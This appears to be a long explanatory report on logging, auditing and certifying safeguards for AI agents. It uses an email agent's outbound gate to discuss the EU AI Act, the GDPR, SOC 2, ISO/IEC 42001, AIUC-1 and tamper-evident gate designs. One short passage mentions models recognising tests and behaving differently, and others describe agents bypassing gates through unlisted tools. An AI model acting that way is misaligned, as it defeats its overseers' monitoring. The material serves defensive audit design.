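4. Justify the choices in the technical documentation, including the precision of timestamps, any limits for the sake of privacy, and what the system does when the log's memory is full.
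5. Reassess the choices in use. The introduction to the international draft concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

CEN's free sample of prEN 18229-1 ends in the first row of the traceability table. The detailed clauses on choosing which events to log, and on retaining and protecting logs, are only in the paid draft and may change after the enquiry.

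*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises the clauses of ISO/IEC 24970 that are not in the free sample. It says that ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger logging. The information to record is largely about errors, such as the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries and the steps to recovery. These fields describe a system crash better than a safeguard's wrong decision. When the gate let the spreadsheet through, for example, there was no error to record. The log would show that decision only if the provider also recorded routine outcomes. The draft standard's contents list does include the outcome of a user request among the triggers.

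Two definitions in CEN's European draft are directly relevant to safeguards. An "event" includes an expected change that does not occur. A message that leaves the firm without any verdict would therefore be an event, although a crashed gate cannot record it, so another component would have to. "Traceability" means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The customer's lawyer wants more than this, because the gate was the right version and was doing its intended job when it made its mistake.

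### The email agent under Article 12

An agent that writes to suppliers is not high-risk merely because it handles customer data. This example assumes that the firm also uses the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. It also assumes that the agent and its gate form a single system and that the logging duties already apply.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events relevant to the three purposes, but it doesn't mention gates, rules or verdicts, so whether the system must log the gate's verdicts is a matter of interpretation. "Block" and "refer" verdicts are easy to include, since each marks a situation in which the system may have been about to cause harm. "Allow" verdicts are more doubtful, because a provider could argue that a routine delivery is not a risk and that 10,000 such entries a month are clutter. The stronger reading includes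 them, because harm occurs through a wrong "allow", and a deployer that keeps only the blocked messages can't monitor what the gate lets through. CEN's edition of the international draft supports this reading, since it gives the approval of a transaction as an example of a decision that a log can contain.

The filter that keeps no records is a harder case. Article 12 applies to the system as a whole and does not require every component to log. If nothing in the system can record events automatically, the provider is clearly in breach. But if the agent's software recorded each message it tried to send, the provider might claim that the system logs enough even though the filter records nothing. That claim is weak given the purposes of the Act, because those records would not show whether the filter had run, and the deployer could not monitor the one component meant to prevent the harm. The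 provider would have a stronger argument if the firm had bought the filter separately and added it to a finished system, because it is unclear whether the provider's duty extends to a part it did not supply.

A high-risk system that left logging off by default, as Amazon Bedrock does for model inputs and outputs, would still "technically allow" logging, as Article 12 requires. Articles 19 and 26 require only that the logs the system generates be kept. If the provider's instructions tell the deployer to switch logging on, the deployer must do so, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions don't mention it, the Act is unclear on whether logging must be on, though the word "automatic" counts against a system that records nothing until a customer changes a setting.

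Article 12 does not require logs to be protected against tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This could be read as covering the log, but much less naturally as covering a firm that edits its own log. The international draft goes further by requiring an organisation to identify its security requirements for integrity and confidentiality, but it describes checks for tampering with log data only as something that logging "can include". The European draft has a subclause on log protection. It also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness together, so a provider that claims integrity under that definition is claiming that the log is accurate and complete, not only that nobody has changed the entries.

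The Commission must still issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Union now requires them to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well. The guidelines may answer some of these questions, but they won't bind the courts. No court can have ruled on the logging duties yet, because they don't yet apply.

### Logs and data protection law

A complete log of the gate's work would hold the names and addresses of everyone the agent wrote to, and copies of the attachments. It would become a second store of the account numbers that rule E-4 exists to protect. The AI Act does not exempt such a log from data protection law. Under the current wording of Article 2, that law applies to personal data that companies handle in connection with their duties under the Act.

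The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts logging in three ways. Data minimisation limits a firm to the personal data it needs for its purpose, which is hard to judge when nobody knows in advance which message will lead to a complaint. Storage limitation forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can also, on certain grounds, ask the firm to erase their data.

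The conflict is less severe where the AI Act clearly requires the record. A firm may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, and it can refuse to erase the data to the extent that the obligation requires it. But Article 12 is vague about which records it requires, so the firm has the least legal protection for the extra records an auditor would most want, such as the full text of messages that the gate allowed. The AI Act also sets a minimum retention period of six months, while the GDPR sets no fixed period and requires a reason for each further month. A firm that deletes everything after six months can easily justify this to a privacy regulator, but it may not have the logs it needs to answer a customer who complains in the eighth month. The draft rule on irreversible harm would give it a reason to keep some logs longer. A firm whose agent is not high-risk has no logging duty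 under Article 12, so it would need another legal ground, such as its legitimate interest in detecting leaks.

CEN's international draft allows filtering, redaction and de-identification of logs, and requires the provider to justify any limits it places on logging for privacy. It gives no estimate of what an auditor would lose through these measures. For the gate's log, the losses would be roughly as follows.

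| What the firm keeps | What an auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full messages and attachments in the log | Judge each verdict again | Nothing, but the privacy risk is greatest |
| Fingerprints in the log, originals in the mail archive | Confirm that an archived file is the one the gate examined, then judge the verdict | The means to judge it, once the firm deletes the original |
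| Selected fields, such as time, recipient, rule version, verdict and number of account numbers found | Count verdicts and compare them with the mail server's list | An independent view of the content |
| Codes instead of names and addresses, with the key held separately | Follow one recipient through the log | The real address, if the firm withholds or deletes the key |

Logging only selected fields is a compromise that fails in this case. The gate never opened the attachment, so the field for account numbers would contain a zero, and the log would support the wrong verdict. This problem arises whenever the safeguard being tested fills in the fields.

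Fingerprints avoid this as long as the original survives, but they don't always remove personal data from the log. A fingerprint of a whole spreadsheet is practically impossible to reverse, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values. A computer that calculates 10 million fingerprints a second can try them all in ten seconds and find the match. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, but then the auditor can't check the fingerprints without the key or help from someone trusted with it.

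The timing of the audit can matter more than any choice of format. If the firm keeps original messages for six months, an auditor who comes every quarter can draw a sample, judge the verdicts against the full text and record the results before the firm deletes anything. The firm then has a measured error rate for the period without having to keep everyone's messages. To preserve a particular message that nobody sampled, the firm has to stop deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, and the GDPR permits it to keep data that it needs for a legal claim. If the customer's first reaction on 14 May is to demand that the firm erase everything it holds about her, she may be asking it to destroy her best evidence. The GDPR lets her ask for restriction instead, under which the firm keeps the data but may use it only for narrow purposes, including her claim.

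## Certifying an AI product: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

The EU's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and do not yet apply, so for most AI agents the demand for evidence comes from customers. Suppose a software company sells the email agent to other businesses as an online service. A bank wants to buy it, but first asks for independent proof that the agent will follow rule E-4 and never send an account number to an outside address other than the customer's own. The company can't let every buyer send in its own auditors, so it looks for a certificate or report that all of them will accept. It considers SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

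| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a company's service and data | The way a company manages its AI work | A particular AI agent or agent system |
| Author of the rules | The US accountants' institute | Two international standards bodies | A start-up that also sells insurance |
| Examiner | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body | The start-up, with an audit firm it has accredited |
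| Result | A report with an opinion | A certificate | A certificate and an audit report |
| Renewal | Usually a new report each year | Every three years, with yearly checks | A yearly audit, with tests every quarter |

### SOC 2: the company chooses the controls

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the SOC 2 criteria. Licensed independent accountants use them to assess controls over an organisation's information systems, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

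One of the security criteria requires a company to restrict the transmission of information to authorised people and processes. It doesn't prescribe a gate or any other means. The company writes its own list of controls and explains how they meet the criteria, and the accountant tests the controls on that list.

A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually between three and twelve months. For example, a company might get a Type 1 report as of 31 December and a Type 2 report for the following six months.

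In December, the accountant reads the settings and watches the safeguard stop a test message. Both the logged gate and the filter that keeps no records can pass on this evidence. For the Type 2 report, the accountant can test the gate by selecting messages from the mail server's list, finding the gate's verdict on each and reapplying E-4. For the filter, the accountant has only change records, any alerts, and visits during the six months. Some accountants might accept one successful test and reliable change records, because the filter is automated. A stricter accountant would ask for evidence that the filter was running in April, and without it would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

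It is easier for the company to leave the filter off its list of controls and instead name one that produces records, such as a quarterly review of who may send email. If the listed controls still meet the criterion, the auditor can issue a clean opinion, and the report the bank reads will not mention the filter.

If the accountant finds a failure, the Type 2 report lists it as an exception. For the gate, the entry might look like this:

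| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gate checks every outgoing message against E-4 before delivery | Selected 45 messages from the mail server's list, found the verdict on each and applied the rule again | Exception: the gate allowed 1 of the 45, although its attachment contained another customer's account number |

An exception doesn't automatically lead to a qualified opinion. If an engineer had switched off attachment scanning for one afternoon, the accountant might decide that the company still met the criterion. If the gate had never read attachments, its design would be flawed, and the December report should have identified that too. The accountant would then probably qualify the opinion unless another control covered attachments. The company can respond to the exception in writing, but the accountant does not audit the response. A buyer who reads only the opinion may therefore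 miss the most useful part of the report.

Some controls are never used during the audit period. If the gate referred no messages to a person in six months, the accountant would state that the approval step wasn't used and therefore wasn't tested. The bank shouldn't take that statement to mean that the step passed.

The report may also leave out controls that E-4 depends on. If the company rents its model from a provider, it can exclude the provider's controls and list what it assumes the provider does. The examination then doesn't cover the model's trained refusal. The report can also list controls that the company's customers must operate themselves, such as a bank keeping its table of customer addresses correct. If a bank clerk enters a supplier's address in that table, the resulting leak need not contradict anything in the report.

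The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system: the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. The certificate confirms that this management system meets the standard, but does not certify the email agent itself.

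An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls. The company decides which apply and justifies any omissions in a statement of applicability. Control A.6.2.8 requires the company to determine at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, which it must do at least while the system is in use. The control itself doesn't list the events to log, set a retention period or require a record from each safeguard.

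Commercial guides sometimes make the rules sound stricter than they are. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, says the EU AI Act requires logging with "forensic integrity" for high-risk AI, but Article 12 of the Act contains no such requirement.

The gate's log would be good evidence for A.6.2.8. The company could still be certified even though the filter keeps no log, because the agent's own software may log enough to satisfy the control. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then checks whether staff follow the management system in practice. If the filter had crashed for a week in April, the certifier might examine how the company handled the incident, but would not normally work out how many messages got through. The company must correct a serious failure before it can receive the certificate, but a plan to correct it may be enough if the failure is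 less serious. The certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment before the three-year certificate expires.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certification of management systems in general, bars certifiers from consulting on the systems they certify and requires that people who did not carry out the audit make the decision on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that these are meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems. It names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses particular difficulties. A more competent certifier will ask better questions about how the company manages the agent, but will still not certify that the agent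 obeys E-4.

### AIUC-1: records and attacks

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the bank wants because it applies to the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the certification in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in six areas.

Its logging requirement, E015, is mandatory. A third-party copy, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, divides it into three parts and gives typical evidence for each.

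| What the company should do | Status | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record enough activity to investigate incidents and explain behaviour, such as inputs, steps and outputs | Core | A screenshot of the logging code or settings, or sample log entries |
| Store logs with suitable retention periods, access limits and treatment of sensitive data | Core | A screenshot of the storage system's settings |
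| Make changes to the log detectable, along with gaps and reordering | Supplemental | A screenshot or document showing, for instance, storage that nobody can overwrite |

Most of this is evidence of configuration. A screenshot from March shows what the settings were in March, and a sample entry shows that the log recorded something at least once. The list does not include a comparison between the gate's log and the mail server's. The part that would help an auditor detect missing entries is supplemental, meaning a company "may" include it. A company could therefore provide typical evidence for both core parts without showing that its log was complete for even one day.

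AERF (2026), a project that promotes its own format for signed records of agents' actions, paraphrases a May 2026 version of the scheme that numbers the integrity requirement E015.4, where the other copy has E015.3. That version is also more specific about agents. Their logs should capture authorisation events, any handover of work to another agent, and the time, inputs and results of each tool call, along with the tool's name and version. When the email agent sent the spreadsheet, the recipient and the attachment would both have been inputs, so such a log could have given an auditor the information needed to apply E-4 again.

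AIUC-1 also requires guardrails, which in AERF's summary include restricting unsafe tool calls, detecting adversarial inputs and preventing harmful outputs. Control D004 requires qualified third parties to test tool calls at least every quarter, according to myctrl.tools. Their report must include the risks they tested, their methods and findings, and how long the company took to fix the problems. Testing tool calls suits the email agent because it does harm by sending messages.

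Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to join the scheme, says a certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the company close gaps in its policies and technical measures, then tests the system in production for problems such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and the audit comes last. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC fully accredited later in the year, describes the auditor's part as a review of production code, configuration and logs. A thorough review of this kind would give the auditor much more evidence than screenshots.

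The unlogged filter might do well against the testers' attacks, since a tester can see without logs whether a forbidden message arrives. The company would still need logs from another component to meet E015. The logged gate would provide those records itself, but it could fail the attacks if it didn't check attachments.

A certified seller receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The bank should ask for the report because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The seller could certify a version that only drafts emails and then sell the bank one that sends them. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

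His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on certified agents that fail. This gives them a reason to be strict when AIUC bears the losses, but much less reason when it doesn't insure the certified agent.

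AIUC also helps close gaps, which adds to the problem because it then tests and certifies a system it helped repair. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could not do that for a management system. In advice to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, AIUC recommends that "functionally independent personnel" review AI systems. The outside auditor provides some of that independence, but AIUC still runs the attacks and makes the final decision.

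Established bodies are nevertheless adopting the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry in June. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC launched a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents in October. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The combined assurance would appeal to the bank because it would provide both evidence about six months of operation and the results of deliberate attacks.

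### Which company keeps which records

The company can show an auditor only the records it can obtain, whichever scheme it chooses. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Auditability is one of its ten principles. The report divides responsibility for managing these risks among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, since none of them can make an agent reliable alone.

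In the bank's case, the seller of the agent is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A workable division of the logging would be:

- the seller records tool calls, the gate's verdicts and changes to the gate, and lets the bank export these records;
- the bank keeps its mail server's delivery log, its changes to the address table and its employees' approvals;
- the model provider keeps a record of which model version answered each call.

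The contract should also set one retention period for all of these records and one way of identifying messages, so that an auditor can match the records. If the seller deletes its verdicts after 30 days and the bank keeps its delivery log for a year, an auditor who arrives in the third month will find delivery records for the first month's messages but not the gate's verdicts on them. A certificate that covers only the seller would not reveal this mismatch.

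### Michael Power's objection

Certification may reward good records more than good safeguards. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a general version of this objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Outsiders can't easily judge whether teaching is good, so auditors examined the systems that universities used to monitor it, and universities produced the paperwork for those systems. Power argued that such paperwork can lose its connection to the work and reassure outsiders without improving anything, or that staff can change the work to suit the audit at the expense of its original purpose.

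Suppose the company's agent has two safeguards. Its model refuses 95 of every 100 improper requests to send an account number, but leaves no separate record of its decisions. Its filter catches only 50 of every 100 violations that reach it, but logs every verdict with the time and the rule version. An auditor can check the filter's settings, retention period and change approvals and find nothing wrong, but has nothing comparable to inspect for the refusals. A SOC 2 report might therefore describe the filter in detail and omit the model's refusals, even though they are the stronger safeguard.

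The company might also respond by changing the agent. It could replace a classifier that recognises confidential material in many forms with a list of forbidden words, because a list is easier to audit. Its audit results would then improve even though more confidential material would leave the bank.

Part of this objection applies to AIUC-1 despite its tests. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy a requirement in the standard's Safety and Society areas, which cover matters of judgment. The Safety area includes preventing harmful outputs, for which developers rely heavily on trained refusal.

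Still, Power's objection applies more strongly to treating records as proof of quality than to keeping them. The customer's lawyer can find out what happened on 14 April from the weak filter's log, but not from the 95% refusal rate. If the company also keeps the messages, someone can use the log to find out how weak the filter is.

### What attacks can show that logs cannot

The main reply to Power is that software auditors can test a safeguard directly instead of relying on paperwork. A tester can send an agent a thousand forbidden requests and count how many succeed, whereas nobody can repeat a university lecture a thousand times with difficult students. The count measures the safeguard's effect whether or not the safeguard keeps a log, so auditors can compare trained refusal and a logged filter by the same measure.

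Attacks are also far better than a random sample of ordinary traffic at revealing a high miss rate. When violations are rare, a random sample can easily contain no errors even if the gate misses half of all violations. But if a tester sent that gate ten forbidden messages, and it had an even chance of missing each one, it would stop all ten in only about one of every 1,000 such tests.

That calculation depends on whether the test messages resemble real violations. If the testers put account numbers only in the body of each message, the gate would stop them all, even though it doesn't check attachments. A seller that knows the scenarios in advance can also tune its agent to pass them. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is a particular problem for trained refusal, because the refusal is the model's own behaviour, but not for a gate that applies a fixed rule.

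A test on the live system can check both the gate and its log. The tester could send 20 forbidden messages, containing invented account numbers, to outside mailboxes under the tester's control, without warning the people who run the gate. The number that arrive measures how well the gate works. The tester then looks for the 20 verdicts in the gate's log. If only 19 are there, the log is incomplete, even if the company has documented it well.

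## Gates that record a verdict before an agent acts

If a gate releases a message before writing its verdict to the log, a crash between the two steps can leave the message with no recorded verdict. A tester who sends 20 forbidden messages and finds only 19 verdicts in the log may have found this fault. Engineers can prevent it by building the gate so that no action runs until the verdict on it is stored.

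### From request to outcome

For the email agent, the design works as follows:

1. The agent requests an action. It can't reach the mail server itself, so it hands the gate a recipient, a text and an attachment. The gate gives the request an identifier.
2. The gate reads these arguments and loads the current version of rule E-4.
3. It applies the rule and reaches a verdict of allow, block or refer.
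4. It writes the verdict to the log and waits for the storage system to confirm that it has saved the entry.
5. Only then does the gate carry out the verdict. After "allow", it sends the exact message it examined. After "block", it returns the reason to the agent. After "refer", it holds the message until a person answers, and logs the answer too.
6. It adds the outcome, such as the mail server's confirmation of delivery, under the same identifier.

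Databases protect their data in a similar way, called write-ahead logging, by logging each change before applying it. Recording the verdict first changes what an auditor finds after a crash, though it doesn't prevent the crash.

| When the gate crashes | If it logs the verdict first | If it logs the verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Just before it sends the message | A verdict without an outcome; the message did not leave | No entry; the message did not leave |
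| Just after it sends the message | A verdict without an outcome; the message left | No entry; the message left |

If the log contains a verdict but no outcome, the auditor can't tell from it whether the agent sent the message, but can look for the message on the mail server. If the gate logs only after the agent acts, the same case leaves no entry to prompt that search.

In step 5, the gate has to send the message itself. If it only returned "allowed", the agent could attach a different file before sending. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) prevents a similar substitution after human approval. Each approval works once, and only for an action whose type, target and parameters match a stored fingerprint. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes a comparable sequence that logs the agent's intention, the call and the result separately, and suspends external email until a person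 authorises it.

### One complete record

The gate's record of the 14 April message might look like this. The gate adds the last row as a second entry after delivery.

| Field | Entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | A-20417 | Which entries belong to this action? |
| Agent, run and user | Accounts agent, run 5521, started by a purchasing clerk | Who or what asked for it, and on whose behalf? |
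| Requested action | Send an email to the supplier's address | What did the agent try to do? |
| Content | Fingerprints of the body and of one attachment | Exactly which text and file were they? |
| Rule | E-4, version 2, with a fingerprint of the rule file | Which rule applied that day? |
| Gate and data | Gate software 3.1; customer address table of 13 April | Which code and data did the verdict depend on? |
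| Parts checked | Body only | What did the gate examine? |
| Finding | No account numbers | What did it find? |
| Verdict and reason | Allow; no account number found | What did it decide, and why? |
| Approval | None required | Did a person have to agree, and who did? |
| Time of verdict | 10:32:07 | Did the verdict come before the action? |
| Link to previous entry | Fingerprint of the entry before | Has anyone changed an earlier entry? |
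| Outcome | Delivered 10:32:09, with the mail server's message number | Did the action happen, and where is the other record of it? |

The "parts checked" field shows when this gate has recorded a verdict without reading a message's attachment. If the log omitted that field, "no account numbers" would appear to cover the whole message, and an auditor would have to open the attachment to find out that it doesn't. The field also lets the auditor list every message in April that had an attachment the gate never read.

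Published designs contain similar lists. The minimum fields in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, include the credential the agent used and a fixed code for each kind of refusal, so that an auditor can count refusals by cause. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a fingerprint of the context behind the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction that led to the call and links showing which earlier data the call relied on. Those links take the most resources to record at scale, but in this case they would show where the agent got the account number.

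### What an auditor needs from the record

Nian and colleagues divide an audit finding into five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each part depends on a separate property of the records, and the researchers propose ways to measure all five.

| Property | What to measure | The record of 14 April |
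|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of required fields for each | All fields present for this message; the share for April requires the mail server's list |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the phases of a run that the log covers, including retries, approvals and handovers | The run number links this message to earlier attempts, if the gate logged them |
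| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record, and time from violation to finding | E-4 requires the archived attachment; at least 30 days passed |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain from user to service, and the length of the chain | Clerk, agent and gate are known, but not who put the account number in the spreadsheet |
| Evidence integrity | A scale from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained logs to 3 (signed), and the cost of checking | Level 2, because each entry has a fingerprint of the one before |

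The customer's lawyer cares about the middle row of the table, but that row depends on the first two, and all of the findings depend on integrity. Even level 3 may not satisfy an outsider, because *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agent software writes, does not accept a chain that the software signs over its own record alone.

The researchers define a system as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each property. They don't say how to choose the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable while keeping very different logs.

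*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026; three of the four authors work at Vast Intelligence Lab) divides evidence into hard and soft. An event is hard evidence for a property if a deterministic program can accept or reject the property using the event and outside reference data, but not the agent's internal state. All other evidence is soft, because it relies on what the model generated.

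The agent's statement "I sent only the price list" is soft evidence, while the attachment's fingerprint is hard evidence of which file was sent, because a program can recalculate it from the archived file. For an agent's "send" call, Ng and colleagues would require the recipient, the body, fingerprints of the attachments and a link to any earlier approval. They acknowledge that a hard check can still be wrong, as when a software test gives unreliable results.

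Ng and colleagues also want a gate at the end of a task, which they call evidence-gated submission. The harness, the software that runs the agent, does not accept a task as done until it has the required evidence. For example, it would accept the email agent's statement "I have written to the supplier" only once it had the mail server's message number.

### How common such records are

Few agent systems have records of this kind. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 40% of the projects it surveyed had no audit trail for security events and 5% had a tamper-evident one. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and harnesses. Eleven captured tool output, but only two documented a gate on submission, and one of those was a benchmark.

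Nian and colleagues looked at security instead, reasoning that a system that accepts unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records. Their scanning tool reported 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The findings are weak evidence about auditability because they concern security flaws rather than missing logs, and only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. The researchers partly concede this weakness by calling the findings a proxy.

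### One path, and no credentials for the agent

A gate can log only the actions that reach it. If the email agent also has a web browser, it could write to the supplier through webmail. If it can run commands, it could start another mail program. Engineers therefore have to list every tool that can affect anything outside the system and either route it through the gate or remove it. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents that run locally, limits its guarantee to the tool calls that its adapters pick up. *ElephantBroker* (2026) has a second checkpoint between the agent and the model partly because some requested tool calls can bypass the first.

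Keeping credentials from the agent is a stronger protection than listing its tools. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, use this to show when a log is complete. Both work for AlphaBitCore, a company whose engineers helped shape the design. In their architecture, a planner proposes actions, a gateway decides on them, a recorder keeps the log, and a separate component called the effector makes the changes. They prove that every lasting change inside the system's declared boundary has an entry, sealed before the change, if four conditions hold:

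- only the effector's credentials can commit such a change;
- before committing, the effector must send an entry to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgement;
- no other credentials can commit a change;
- nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

The proof relies on the facts that any change has to go through the effector, the effector can't commit without an acknowledgement, and nobody can forge one. An auditor can therefore check part of the log's completeness by checking who has the passwords. Comparing 10,000 deliveries with 10,000 verdicts shows whether the log was complete for one month. Evidence that no other account could send mail from the firm's server that month also supports the conclusion that the log was complete, and the firm's access records may already contain that evidence.

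The conclusion fails if someone leaves a mail password in a file that the agent can read. Rhodes and Kang allow for this in their main result. The chance that an attacker gets a false history past their checker is at most

(chance of breaking the cryptography) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock,

where the three ε terms are the probabilities of a missing entry, an undeclared input and a clock error. The first term is negligible. The others depend on how well the company runs its systems, and the paper gives no values for them, so the formula shows where the risk lies without measuring it.

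Rhodes and Kang also simulated direct writes that skipped the gateway and several kinds of tampering with the log, running 10,000 trials of each class of attack. The checker rejected every attack and accepted every unmodified log. They say this result follows from the construction and confirms only that the mechanism works.

The agent should not hold credentials for the log either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a cybersecurity centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. A gateway outside the agent can provide such a log because, as Zhao points out, the agent does not write the gateway's record.

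### Rules as versioned files

To apply "the rule in force on 14 April", the gate must have the rule in a form that software can read, and the firm must keep every old version. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, store a fingerprint of the whole set of rules with each decision. The authors are at universities in Klagenfurt and Kinshasa. Their gate receives a structured request and applies these tests in order:

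1. If any matching rule says deny, the verdict is deny.
2. If any matching rule calls for review, or required evidence is missing, or no rule matches at all, the verdict is review.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is allow.

The order of the rules in the file has no effect, so adding a permissive rule can't cancel a prohibition. Other documents, however many, also can't replace the specific evidence a rule requires, such as an approved change ticket.

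If the firm keeps its old rules, an auditor can replay an April request under April's rules. The firm can also test a new rule on old requests. After the complaint, it might write version 3 of E-4 to cover attachments, upgrade the gate to read them, and run April's 10,000 messages through both versions on a test system. Messages that version 2 allowed but version 3 blocks are likely to be earlier leaks. The comparison would also show how many legitimate messages version 3 would stop.

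Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their gate on 60,000 synthetic cases. It agreed with the answer key in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that the key did not. But the key follows the same logic as the gate, so this mostly shows that the software does what its designers specified. Removing one part at a time is more informative:

| Part removed | Share of all cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
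| Check for required evidence | 28.7% |
| Priority of deny over other verdicts | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Mandatory human review | 8.9% |
| Use of the right rule version for the date | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

They then had two people independently judge 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law. The two agreed on every case, marking 80 as allow, 20 as review and 50 as deny. The gate did not wrongly allow any action, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable ones to a person. Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the same scenarios, also wrongly allowed none and made only four errors, three of which sent a forbidden action to review instead of denying it.

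On these cases, the language model agreed with people more closely than the fixed rules did. Two other rule engines produced the same 30 needless reviews as VeriWeave, which suggests that the rules were too cautious, not that the engine was faulty. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 acceptable messages a month would send 3,750 of them to human review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams with too many reviews may approve them mechanically or bypass the gate. They recommend starting in shadow mode, in which the gate records its verdicts but doesn't block anything.

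### When the log is unavailable

A firm must decide in advance whether an agent stops when storage fails and the gate can't write its verdict. In Muruaga's design, the agent stops. He lists six conditions for every action, including a verified identity, permission for the action, human approval where the stakes are high enough, and a reachable evidence store. A reachable store can still fail to save an entry, so his gateway must also commit the record before the action runs. In one test, an agent tried to act while the store was down, and the gate denied the action. *CATP* also blocks an action when the gate fails to save its record.

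Whether a gate should halt the agent or let it continue when the storage for verdicts is down should depend on the type of action. Storage that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An agent that sends 10,000 emails a month at an even rate would send about ten in that time. Halting would delay those emails, while continuing would send them without a recorded verdict and let an attacker who can fill up the storage choose which emails go unrecorded. Halting therefore seems clearly better for email. But if an agent shuts down overheating machinery, failing to act would do more harm than failing to record the verdict.

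A gate may also lose records when nothing has failed. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the gate in the operating system, appends each decision to a ring buffer, which normally overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A firm that may need those entries later has to copy them elsewhere first.

Relying on one gate creates other risks. If the gate crashes, all the agent's work stops. A mistake in one rule affects every message, as the unread attachments show. An attacker who takes over the gate could approve anything and log it as proper. Muruaga assumes that this doesn't happen, as do Mohsenzadegan and colleagues. A firm can run several copies of the gate to survive a crash, but the copies share the same mistakes. Rhodes and Kang's proof covers only a single logical gateway, and they leave voting among several gateways for future work.

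### What the gates stopped

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gate that some of them helped build. It checks the arguments of each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the result would show with 95% confidence only that Aegis misses at most about 6% of attacks. All the paper's experiments use the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

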